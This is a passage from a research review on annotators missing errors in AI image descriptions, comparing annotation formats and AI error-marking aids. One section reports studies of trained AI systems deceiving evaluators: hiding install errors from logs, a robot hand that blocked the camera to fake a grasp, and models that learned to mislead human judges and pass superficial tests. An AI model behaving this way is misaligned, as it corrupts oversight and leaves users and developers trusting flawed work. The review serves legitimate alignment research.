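Misses differ from random label swaps because they depend on the content of the image and the description. Annotators probably miss a wrong shade on a small object more often than a wrong noun in a short caption. Shekhar and colleagues found that their annotators tended to miss the same errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a similar pattern in text, where people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

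Uneven mistakes would still be fairly harmless if the right answer usually won, but mistakes that favour one kind of response are more serious. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain the difference in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper about whether stress changes what annotators prefer. Independent errors centred on the right answer fade as the number of labels grows. Errors that lean one way don't average out, even if annotators make them independently. If annotators also share the same errors, each additional label adds less new information. The paper proposes tests of the stress idea and has no results yet, but the statistical point doesn't depend on stress. If people who missed the error preferred detailed descriptions, their mistakes would lean one way too.

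In one version of the experiment, Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, and in another, those of the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both reward models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings when the close pairs were swapped and 23% when the clear ones were. Wu's explanation is that close pairs disproportionately influence what a reward model learns.

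Gao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. One of their three ways of adding mistakes also made them more common in close pairs, but it did about as much harm as random swaps at the same overall rate. This is probably because their simulated annotators were always more likely than not to choose the better response, however close the pair, whereas every close pair in Wu's version had the wrong label. The harm seems to depend on whether most of the labels within some group of pairs are wrong, which also happens when h falls below the threshold of 1 − 1/(2q).

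Two descriptions that differ only in the colour of a cup are probably a close pair. Wu's swaps are still more extreme than missed errors, because some annotators will notice even a subtle error. Wu also used only text, and pairs that are close for a reward model may not be the ones people find hard.

Existing corrections for random mistakes wouldn't solve this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues' method requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong. Gao and colleagues had some success with keeping only high-confidence preferences, but a reward model assigns low confidence to preferences about things annotators rarely notice. This filtering might therefore remove the few labels that could teach a model about wrong shades.

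In an ordinary project, accuracy on test pairs would not show the damage either, because the same annotators usually label both the training and test pairs and favour the same false descriptions in both. Wu left the test labels unchanged, so accuracy on them could show at least some of the damage.

### Training on what evaluators can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general version of this problem, in which evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. They form a belief about the rest and judge the system by how good the result seems. Training on that feedback favours whatever looks best to the evaluators.

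In one example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A suspicious evaluator would mark the agent down for the missing entry. But if the evaluator usually assumes that the agent never tried, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

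Lang and colleagues prove that this is part of a pattern. Suppose the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and training on the feedback settles on behaviour that isn't actually the best. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained behaviour must then have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the results by more. In "overjustification", the system gives up some real performance so that the evaluator underestimates its results less. The proof also covers DPO.

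The comparison with image descriptions is loose, because annotators have the whole photograph in front of them and two annotators may notice different things in it. But an annotator who notices only part of the photograph and assumes the rest of the description is right resembles the trusting evaluator. A false colour they don't check is like the hidden error message. Overjustification might look like a description that covers only large, easily confirmed objects and leaves out the pot boiling over.

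Developers can sometimes correct for missed errors if they know what evaluators can see and what evaluators assume about the rest. Lang and colleagues built this knowledge into training in four small simulations, and in three of them it produced the best behaviour when ordinary training had not. But if no annotator ever notices a certain kind of error, the feedback doesn't show which descriptions contain it, even if developers know that h is zero.

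In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to stop between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More careful evaluators might not have solved it, since the original view made depth hard to judge.

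Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something similar happens with text and code under ordinary training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. People had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They approved more of the models' work after training, but the work was hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

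| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which tasks it failed. The people judging the programs spent slightly longer on each one after training and ran slightly more tests, so the rise doesn't come from less effort either.

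The programs show most clearly how training can make errors harder for people to find. In a pilot study, people had checked programs mainly by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of a person's tests and still fail more thorough ones. They also contained fewer of the mistakes people looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and their code was harder to follow.

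When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. However, the reward for programs was a stand-in for human judgment, and the models were small ones from 2023.

Wen and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing that training moves errors to where evaluators don't look. None of the four groups that built preference datasets for image descriptions tested for this. Yu and colleagues counted several kinds of error before and after training, but most of their counts relied on people marking the errors they noticed.

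Training might remove the errors that annotators notice and leave the others alone, so that a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to see. Or it might add new errors that are hard to see, as the reward for unchecked detail would lead us to expect. To find out which happens, researchers could have the model describe the same images before and after training, and count the false claims of each kind using records that don't depend on annotators noticing the errors. Computer-generated scenes would work well because the software that draws a kitchen has an exact record of every cup and its colour.

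## Asking annotators about one claim at a time

A project can ask annotators directly about each detail it wants checked, such as the colour of a cup. Several annotation formats do this by dividing a description into parts and collecting a judgment on every part. These formats direct annotators' attention without hinting at where an error might be, unlike AI systems that flag suspicious claims.

### One description in six formats

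The kitchen description makes about 22 claims in 5 sentences and 52 words. The number of judgments it needs depends heavily on the format.

| Format | Judgments | What the annotator decides about the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Whole description | 1 | Whether any of the five sentences contains an error |
| Sentence by sentence | 5 | Whether "A red cup stands to the left of the bread" is true |
| One question per claim | 22 | Whether there is a cup, whether it is red, and whether it is left of the bread |
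| Two questions per element | About 31 | Much the same, plus questions such as what colour the cup is |
| Marking words | Up to 52 | Whether to click on "red" |
| One question per claim, with boxes | 22, plus 11 boxes | The three questions about the cup, after drawing a box around it |

Gordon and colleagues used the sentence-by-sentence format. Their raters judged each sentence in the context of its paragraph, because a rater can't check that a dog sleeps "behind her" without knowing who "her" refers to.

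The question formats come from research on AI image generators, where the text comes first and the annotator checks whether the image matches it. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to pick out the elements of a text and write two questions about each. For "a wet dog", the model writes "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" After another model filters out bad questions, the texts average 10.5 words and 6.3 questions each. At that rate, the kitchen description would have about 31 questions.

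In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) presented a method meant to produce questions that each cover a single fact. A "no" to "Is there a red cup?" could mean that there is no cup or that the cup is another colour. When experts reviewed the questions for 30 texts, 96.5% of the new method's questions asked about one fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. The method also records which questions depend on others. For example, an annotator who says there is no dog skips the four questions about its colour, its position and whether it is asleep.

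Marking words requires the fewest decisions of any format, although it looks the most detailed. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators clicked on wrong words and double-clicked on doubtful ones. An annotator who never looks at the cup clicks on nothing, so "red" counts as correct, just as unmarked text did for Gunjal and colleagues. With questions, the annotator has to give an answer about the colour, although they can still click "yes" without looking.

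### Questions that don't suggest an answer

The question "Is the cup red?" directs the annotator's attention to the cup, much as the correct words directed attention in the third flicker experiment. But it also suggests an answer, as the visible names did for Penquitt and colleagues' annotators. "What colour is the cup?" directs attention there too, without mentioning red. If the annotator hasn't read the description, they can't copy the colour from it, and the project can later compare their answer with the description.

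Someone then has to decide whether "navy" matches "blue". Hu and colleagues avoid this by offering a few possible answers. An open question about the cup's colour also implies that there is a cup, so the project would have to ask about that first. Hu and colleagues wrote their questions for AI systems to answer. To test whether open questions help people catch more errors, a project could plant wrong colours and ask about them both ways.

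Splitting a sentence can also lose the connection between its claims. Suppose a description says that a red cup is to the left of the bread, but the red cup is on the shelf and the cup to the left of the bread is blue. An annotator can truthfully confirm that there is a red cup and that there is a cup to the left of the bread, although the description is false. Wiles and colleagues found a similar gap in the questions for "A wood carving of an owl". The questions covered the owl, the carving and the wood, but not whether the carving was of an owl.

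The software that writes the questions can also mishandle negatives. For "A church without a steeple", it generated the question "Does the church have a steeple?" with "yes" as the expected answer. An annotator who correctly answered "no" for an accurate image would have lowered its score. For another text, about a place with no cars, annotators marked every word as correct for all four models' images, but the images scored only 0.5 to 0.67 out of 1 on the questions.

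### Pointing to the evidence

Asking the annotator to point to the cup before judging its colour would solve the problem of the two cups. If they point to the cup on the shelf, a reviewer can see the mistake. Pointing also leaves a record for claims that the annotator accepts, which the boxes in *GAVEL* do not.

Pointing can also help with counting. For part of the data in *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), annotators pointed to something, described it, and then pointed to every other instance of it in the image. An annotator who did this with the lemons would produce a count without having read the word "three".

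Drawing boxes takes much longer. *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier project in which annotators took 408 seconds to draw boxes around 8.7 things per image, or about 47 seconds per box. At that rate, the 11 boxes for the kitchen would take nearly nine minutes, not counting the time to judge colours or positions. Clicking once on each object should be much faster and would still show which cup the annotator meant.

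An invented object has no location to point to. For *Mismatch Quest*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) used software to write false captions and draw a box around the part of the image that contradicted each one. When a caption mentioned a toaster that wasn't in the kitchen, the software drew the box around a refrigerator. People face the same difficulty, so a pointing format needs a "not there" button. Annotators still have to decide when they have searched enough to press it.

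People don't always agree even when a box marks the relevant part of the image. To build a test set for the same project, three annotators judged whether each explanation, marked phrase and box correctly identified a mismatch. All three approved everything, or at least agreed with each other, in only 66% of cases. Models had produced the phrases and boxes, so some of the disagreement may have been about badly placed boxes rather than the images.

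### Agreement under different formats

Wiles and colleagues compared four formats. Forty people judged images that four models had generated from about 2,000 texts. About half of the texts came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the rest to test particular skills, such as colour and counting. The work took 2,675 hours and produced about 108,000 answers, an average of roughly 90 seconds each. Marking words took about 30 seconds longer than giving a single rating.

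The table shows average agreement between annotators (1 would be perfect).

| Format | Texts from existing datasets | Texts testing particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Marking words | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Choosing the better of two images | 0.45 | 0.55 |

People agreed most when they marked words or answered questions, and least when they compared two images. But higher agreement doesn't mean that they noticed more. Three people who rated an image for "The raccoon holds the cat" all saw that something was wrong, but gave it 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 because they disagreed about how heavily to penalise the problem. Asking whether the raccoon is holding the cat would remove much of that disagreement without helping anyone see the picture better.

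Annotators can agree more often while catching fewer errors. Suppose two annotators check 100 false claims. With one format, each independently catches 60, so both catch 36, both miss 16, and they agree on 52. With another format, both catch the same 20 claims, so they agree on all 100, but each catches a third as many errors as before. Wiles and colleagues treated human ratings as the standard for judging everything else, so their figures can't show which format caught the most errors.

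The formats also led to different preferences. When the researchers used scores from any of the first three formats to predict which of two images people would choose, about 71% of the predictions were correct, even for texts selected because annotators tended to agree on them. A project that switched from ranking responses to checking claims could end up with quite different preference pairs. The new pairs might be better, since people who rank responses can forgive an error they have noticed, but the comparison doesn't show which preferences were more accurate.

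Annotators did express more doubt in the detailed formats. For the texts about particular skills, 2% to 4% of the single ratings were "unsure", compared with 18% to 26% when people marked words and 30% to 33% when they answered questions. A project can send doubtful claims to a second person, but not if the doubt is recorded only as a rating of 4 out of 5.

Image descriptions would probably produce less agreement than these texts. Among the texts from existing datasets, those people disagreed about most averaged 173 characters, and those they agreed about most averaged 54. The kitchen description has about 240 characters.

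### Effort over half an hour

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's work changed during a session. Participants had 30 minutes to check AI descriptions of up to 100 short video clips. Half the descriptions contained errors. One group answered yes or no, another marked wrong words, a third replaced wrong words (much as RLHF-V's annotators did), and a fourth wrote whatever they liked.

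Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by marking words. Correcting words and writing freely took longest. Everyone sped up, mostly after the first 25 clips. Quality scores held fairly steady until the last 25 clips and then fell. Free writing started with the highest scores but dropped the most and ended below both marking and correcting.

The scores don't show which format caught the most errors, because people also earn credit for leaving true words unmarked. The researchers divided "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" into four parts: the person, the action, the clothes and the place. If the pile is really made of towels, someone who overlooks this and marks nothing is still right about three of the four parts and scores 75%, while someone who makes the same mistake in the yes-or-no group scores zero.

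People who wrote freely could also score above 100% by adding accurate details, so their scores may have fallen partly because they stopped adding details rather than because they missed more errors. The results exclude 13 of the original 149 participants because their scores averaged below 60%. Ordinary annotators could do worse than these results, since some of them would score below 60%.

The researchers then trained two video models on each kind of feedback and tested whether they could recognise wrong descriptions. Models trained on free writing were right 90% and 75% of the time, compared with 80% and 65% for those trained on yes-or-no answers. This is weak evidence for free writing because the test used only 10 clips. The models also received people's feedback with each description, so they could get some answers from the feedback without using the video.

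Even so, the late drop in quality matters for longer formats. An annotator who answered 22 questions about each of 100 descriptions would answer 2,200 in all, most with an obvious "yes".

### Smaller questions make errors rarer

Splitting descriptions into claims also lowers the share of items that are false. One wrong colour makes one of the kitchen description's 5 sentences false, or 20%, but only one of its 22 claims, or 4.5%. If GPT-5's sentences average 4.4 claims, as in the kitchen description, and each false sentence contains one false claim, the error rate falls from 6.5% of sentences to about 1.5% of claims.

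The annotator in the earlier GPT-5 example, with a d′ of 2.5, missed 43% of the false sentences. With the same d′ on single claims, they would miss 67% of the false ones. Splitting the sentences would have to raise their d′ to about 3.1 to keep the miss rate at 43%, and higher still for them to catch more errors. Splitting might well produce an improvement that large, since a question about one colour is easier than a question about a whole sentence, but nobody has measured it.

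False alarms also add up. An annotator who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims will object to at least one claim in 20% of accurate descriptions that contain 22 claims. If the annotator judges whole sentences with the same 1% error rate, they will object to 5% of accurate descriptions that contain five sentences.

A cheaper option is to ask only about colours, numbers, positions and readable text. This would roughly halve the number of questions about the kitchen and avoid asking whether there is a woman in a photograph that plainly shows one. A larger share of the questions would also involve errors, if models now make most of their mistakes about such details. Questions about objects would still be worth including for models that often invent objects.

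### Describing the image before reading about it

Even 22 careful questions would not reveal that the description leaves out the boiling pot, because all of them come from the description. An annotator is more likely to notice the pot if they describe the photograph themselves before reading the model's description.

Pont-Tuset and colleagues had 156 full-time annotators describe images aloud while moving a mouse over whatever they were talking about. Speaking took 40 seconds on average, and typing out the recording took another 104. The resulting descriptions averaged 36.5 words and 10.8 nouns, compared with 10.5 words and 3.6 nouns in COCO's captions.

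The descriptions were also accurate. The researchers checked 1,582 nouns and verbs in 100 of them and found that 98.0% were right, which leaves about one wrong word for every three descriptions. They had already discarded 23.5% of annotations because the typed text didn't match the recording closely enough. They didn't check written captions the same way, so the figure doesn't show that speaking and pointing made people more accurate.

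The check didn't cover colours, and the descriptions contained only 1.6 adjectives on average. Someone describing the kitchen this way would probably mention the pot and perhaps the cup, but might not say that the cup was blue. Describing first is therefore better for finding omissions than wrong colours. To catch both, a project would still need to ask annotators about the cup's colour.

More specific instructions might help. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), the first annotator tries to mention everything identifiable in the image, including the colour, number, size, shape, material and position of objects. Later annotators see the image and the text so far, and add missing details and correct errors by voice. Only the first annotator sees the image without a description that could influence them, so the others are in much the same position as someone checking a model's output.

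Other projects set a minimum speaking time. PixMo initially had three people describe each image for at least 60 seconds each. It later switched to one person speaking for at least 90 seconds, and reports that quality did not suffer. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) also requires at least 60 seconds per image, but stops the recording after three minutes to limit fatigue. It compares the automatic transcript with the annotator's edited version, partly to catch people who paste in a model's description.

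In ImageInWords, people write about one object at a time and then revise the whole description. However, Gordon and colleagues note that a vision-language model writes the first draft, so people can miss what the model missed or accept its mistakes.

Someone still has to compare the independent description with the model's. Ananthram and colleagues' art history students did this slowly, but the expert descriptions in that study were exhaustive. Comparing the model's text with 40 seconds of speech should be much quicker.

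A project could also record where annotators look. Pont-Tuset and colleagues mention an earlier project, SNAG, that tracked people's gaze while they described images, but the equipment was so expensive and complicated that it covered only 100 images. A mouse is cheaper and gives a rough record of what annotators attend to. Neither record proves that an annotator noticed the cup's colour, since people in the blink experiment often looked straight at a change and missed it.

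Instructions to look over the whole image have the same problem. Radiology students often learn to inspect a scan in a fixed order so they don't skip any part. Research has found that this training widened the area people looked at but didn't reduce their misses. An annotator told to work through the kitchen from left to right would probably look at the stove, but might still not think the pot worth mentioning. Asking "Is anything in this photograph dangerous?" would give them a reason to notice that the pot was boiling over.

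## Pointing annotators to suspected errors

Annotators who are asked about every claim in a mostly true description spend most of their attention on true claims. A project can also have an AI model look for likely errors first and show them to annotators. In the kitchen example, the model might highlight the words "red cup", draw a box around the cup in the photograph, or write a short critique such as "The cup beside the bread looks blue". The annotator then checks the photograph and decides whether the claim is false.

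Like the correct words in the third flicker experiment, a correct hint should help annotators find an error sooner. But if the model highlights the cup and not the lemons, they may assume the number of lemons is right.

### When hints raise the catch rate

Suppose annotators catch a share h of false claims without hints. With hints, the model marks a share m of the false claims, and annotators catch a share a of the marked ones and u of the unmarked ones. The share they catch overall is

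total = m × a + (1 − m) × u

and this is higher than h when

m > (h − u) / (a − u)

The next table uses invented rates. Annotators catch 60% of errors without hints, 90% of marked errors, and 45% of unmarked ones.

| Errors marked, out of 100 | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| 33 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| 80 | 72 | 9 | 81 |

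At these rates, the model has to mark more than a third of the errors before hints help. If annotators caught only 30% of unmarked errors, it would have to mark more than half. If hints didn't affect unmarked errors at all, even a model that marked very few errors would help a little.

### What happens to unmarked cancers

Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and psychologists have studied what people do when the software misses a cancer. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) taught 24 people without medical training to recognise a cancer, then had them search thousands of mammograms, 2% of which contained it. A red box took the place of the software's mark. Of every 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 in images with a box elsewhere, and 20 in images without a box.

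People missed 5.6% of the cancers inside a box, 14.8% when the box was somewhere else, and 25.8% when there was no box. Another group, who searched without boxes, missed 10.2%. Averaged over the 100 cancers, the people with boxes missed 11.5%, so the boxes may have slightly increased misses overall. By the formula, the boxes would have had to mark more than about 69% of the cancers to reduce misses, and they marked only 60%. But the group with boxes searched 5,000 of the low-prevalence images and the other group only 1,000, so some of the extra misses may have come from tiredness or boredom.

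The harm didn't appear in every version of the experiment. When people had to look for several kinds of mass, those with boxes missed 16.3% of the cancers in images without a box, compared with 20.0% for people who never saw boxes. The group with boxes was also much more willing to report a mass. In cancer-free images without a box, its false alarm rate was 32.2%, compared with 13.1% for the other group.

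Kunar and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, in which people searching for a letter T among Ls missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. That difference alone doesn't show that marks do harm, since it would also appear if marks helped people find the marked targets and had no effect on the others. To measure harm, researchers need to know how often people miss the same targets when nothing is marked.

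A 2026 study of ten professional mammogram readers made that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers first examined the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same readers, gives their median experience as 14 years.

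Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed much less than their verdicts. When the tool had missed a cancer, their eyes paused for an average of 0.54 seconds at a time, compared with 0.56 without the tool. This suggests that the readers often looked much the same way but were less willing to call what they saw a cancer, though average pause lengths can't show whether they looked at the right spot.

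The tool also reduced some false alarms. It gave each marked area a score out of 100, and on one healthy mammogram it marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly reported something on this mammogram when working alone, and only two did with the tool. The low scores apparently reassured them. A low score might also reassure annotators about a claim in an image description, whether the claim is true or false.

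The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers the tool missed. If readers caught 90% of the cancers it marked (a hypothetical figure), they would do better overall with any tool that marked more than 63% of cancers. Results are better with a more typical mix of cases. In a study by Gommers and colleagues, described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support. But the study found no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity or specificity, so the improvement was probably modest.

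### Wrong suggestions and experience

A model can also give people a wrong answer outright. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

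| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not also rate the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the gap could be because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and may not apply to a tool in real use.

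Experience also mattered in two studies of medical imaging. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. When the marks were false, inexperienced readers called the scans normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without marks. Very experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

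*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. This figure counts only changes from right to wrong, so it isn't comparable with the gaps in the table. Experts who were more confident in their AI-assisted decisions also tended to rely more on the AI, so an annotator's confidence may be an even poorer guide to accuracy when hints are on the screen.

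For most image descriptions, annotators should be better than inexperienced radiologists at rejecting a false hint. If the model wrongly labels a blue cup as red, anyone with normal colour vision can look at the cup and see the mistake. Expertise helps less when a hint is missing, because an annotator who assumes the cup is described correctly may never check it.

### Critiques written by a model

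A written critique is easier to check than a highlight because it gives a reason. The early evidence for critiques comes from text and code. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone.

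For image descriptions, Gordon and colleagues trained a critic called VNLI-Critique. To get examples of errors, they generated descriptions of photographs with more than 70 versions of a vision-language model, and people labelled each sentence and explained what was wrong with the false ones. They then trained the critic, a 10-billion-parameter model, on two tasks. In the first, it takes the image, a sentence and the text before that sentence, and predicts whether the sentence fits the image. In the second, the prompt states that the sentence is inaccurate, and the model generates an explanation of why.

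The critic scored a macro-F1 of 0.76 on Gunjal and colleagues' M-HalDetect. Macro-F1 averages how well a detector identifies true sentences and how well it identifies false ones, with 1 being perfect. Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller general-purpose model without the special training, scored 0.75, so the training made little difference on this test.

The critic did much better at ranking 14 vision-language models by the accuracy of their descriptions than at finding individual errors. Its ranking by the share of fully correct descriptions had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Ranking was easier because the models differed so much. Their share of correct sentences ranged from 45.6% to 97.1%, so a detector that missed half of every model's errors could still put the models in the right order.

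Gordon and colleagues had a language model use the critiques to rewrite the false sentences. They report that this improved the sentences' factuality by 46% in one dataset and 51% in another, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. They did not test whether annotators caught more errors when shown the critiques, so the results don't give a value for a or u.

The second prompt could mislead annotators if a project did show them the critiques. It presupposes that the sentence is wrong, so when the first answer flags a correct sentence, the model has to explain an error that isn't there. An annotator might immediately reject a false objection like "The cup is green", but a plausible objection to a true claim about a distant sign could persuade them. A project could reduce this risk by letting the model withdraw its objection when it can't find a specific error.

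The critic may also have learned to miss the errors that people miss. Its training labels came from majority votes, so an error that most annotators overlooked was labeled correct.

### How accurate the markers are

Saito and colleagues tested 21 AI models as detectors on descriptions by eight vision-language models. Each detector scored how well a sentence fitted its image. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50.

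| Detector | Average | On its own descriptions | Best other detector on the same descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8 | 54.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 4 (109 billion parameters) | 70.6 | 59.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 58.2 | 80.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector on average but barely beat guessing on its own descriptions. Detectors' bias toward their own writing isn't the only reason, since no detector scored above 62.2 on those descriptions. The case for having a different model mark suspected errors is clearer for Llama 4 and GPT-4o, because Gemini 3 Pro scored over 20 points higher on each model's descriptions than that model did.

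The detectors received each sentence separately, without its position, so their tendency to accept early sentences must come from the sentences themselves. Opening sentences are often general, such as "The image shows a kitchen", and the detectors seem more likely to accept sentences in that style.

Finding the wrong words in a sentence is harder still. When Saito and colleagues told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to find the false part, the best model found only 24.2% of the false segments on average. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were not among the four. Until detectors improve at this, highlighting a whole sentence is safer than highlighting a word, because a highlight on "left" could draw attention away from an error such as "red" in the same sentence.

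Averaging the scores of two detectors usually helped. Llama 4 and GPT-5 mini together reached 86.0 on ShareGPT's descriptions, 4.5 points above the better of the two alone. On Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions, they gained only 1.7 points, to 57.9.

The GPT-5 example from the discussion of rare errors illustrates what these scores mean for an annotator. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro marks suspected errors in GPT-5's sentences, on which its AUROC was 75.8. If its scores for true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and a threshold that wrongly marks 10% of true sentences would mark 39% of the false ones. In 1,000 sentences, it would mark 25 of the 65 false sentences and about 94 true ones, so roughly four in five marks would be wrong.

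Without marks, the annotator in that example caught 37 of the 65 false sentences. Suppose the marks don't help them see anything better and only change how suspicious a sentence has to seem before they object. Errors are more common among marked sentences than unmarked ones. If the annotator adjusts perfectly to this difference, they will miss 49% of the unmarked errors instead of 43%, but they will catch about 40 errors in all. Even if they caught every marked error, the total would be at most 46.

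The calculation assumes that the annotator and the model suspect the same sentences only because both notice real errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the gain will be smaller. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but the vision-language models they check are improving too, and Saito and colleagues found that better models' errors were harder to detect.

### Whether people and models miss the same errors

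Which errors a model marks matters more than its overall catch rate. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and annotators without hints catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The table compares two models that each mark 50 of these errors. Its other rates are also invented, and assume that marks help annotators catch marked errors but make them somewhat more likely to miss unmarked ones.

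| What the model marks | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| The 50 easy errors | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| The 50 hard errors | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The first model makes the result slightly worse because annotators would have caught most of the errors it marks without the marks. The formula for m can't show this because it treats marked and unmarked errors as equally hard to catch.

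On simple captions, people and current detectors seem about equally good at detecting errors. GPT-5 mini had an AUROC of 94.6 on captions with one swapped noun, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.3, and Shekhar and colleagues' annotators had an estimated d′ of 2.4. On sentences written by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini's AUROC was 64.1, a d′ of about 0.5. There is no comparable figure for people because Saito and colleagues used human labels as the correct answers, so the benchmark also can't measure how much a detector would add to what people already find.

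Other evidence is mixed. Neuhaus and Hein found that models reported many of the same motorcycles and laptops that annotators had labelled by mistake. Language models also rate hallucinated sentences as more plausible than true ones, and annotators with similar expectations may accept them for the same reason. But the detector that mistook a huge keyboard for a phone made an error that people would catch at once. Detectors are also poor at catching wrong counts and directions, while an annotator can easily count three lemons if prompted.

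A project could answer the question more directly by planting errors and measuring how often annotators and a detector each miss them, broken down by kind. If the detector were good at colours but bad at counting, the project could show annotators the detector's hints about colours and ask them to count everything themselves.

To help find real errors, a reviewer could take sentences that annotators accepted but several detectors rejected, and check the disputed detail in a larger view of the photograph. This would find errors that annotators miss but detectors catch, but not errors that both miss.

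### Judging first and seeing the hint afterwards

One way to limit over-reliance is to have annotators judge a sentence before they see the hint, then let them change their answer. Radiologists do the same with detection software, and call it using the software as a second reader. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, this order lets them do their usual systematic search before the software can influence them.

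*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with 20 people without medical training. They searched mammograms with red boxes like those in the 2017 experiments, and a tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared at the same time as the mammogram, and 21% when they answered first and then saw the boxes, with no reliable change in false alarms.

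The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. But people who judged first missed more of the cancers inside a box (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. Judging first made no reliable difference for cancers in images without a box.

That improvement may not mean that people found more cancers. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, so someone who trusted a misplaced box and changed their answer to "present" scored a hit without seeing the cancer. Their second answers took about half a second on average, which left little time for a new search. Kunar also thinks trust in the box is the likelier explanation, and recommends asking people to point to the target in future experiments.

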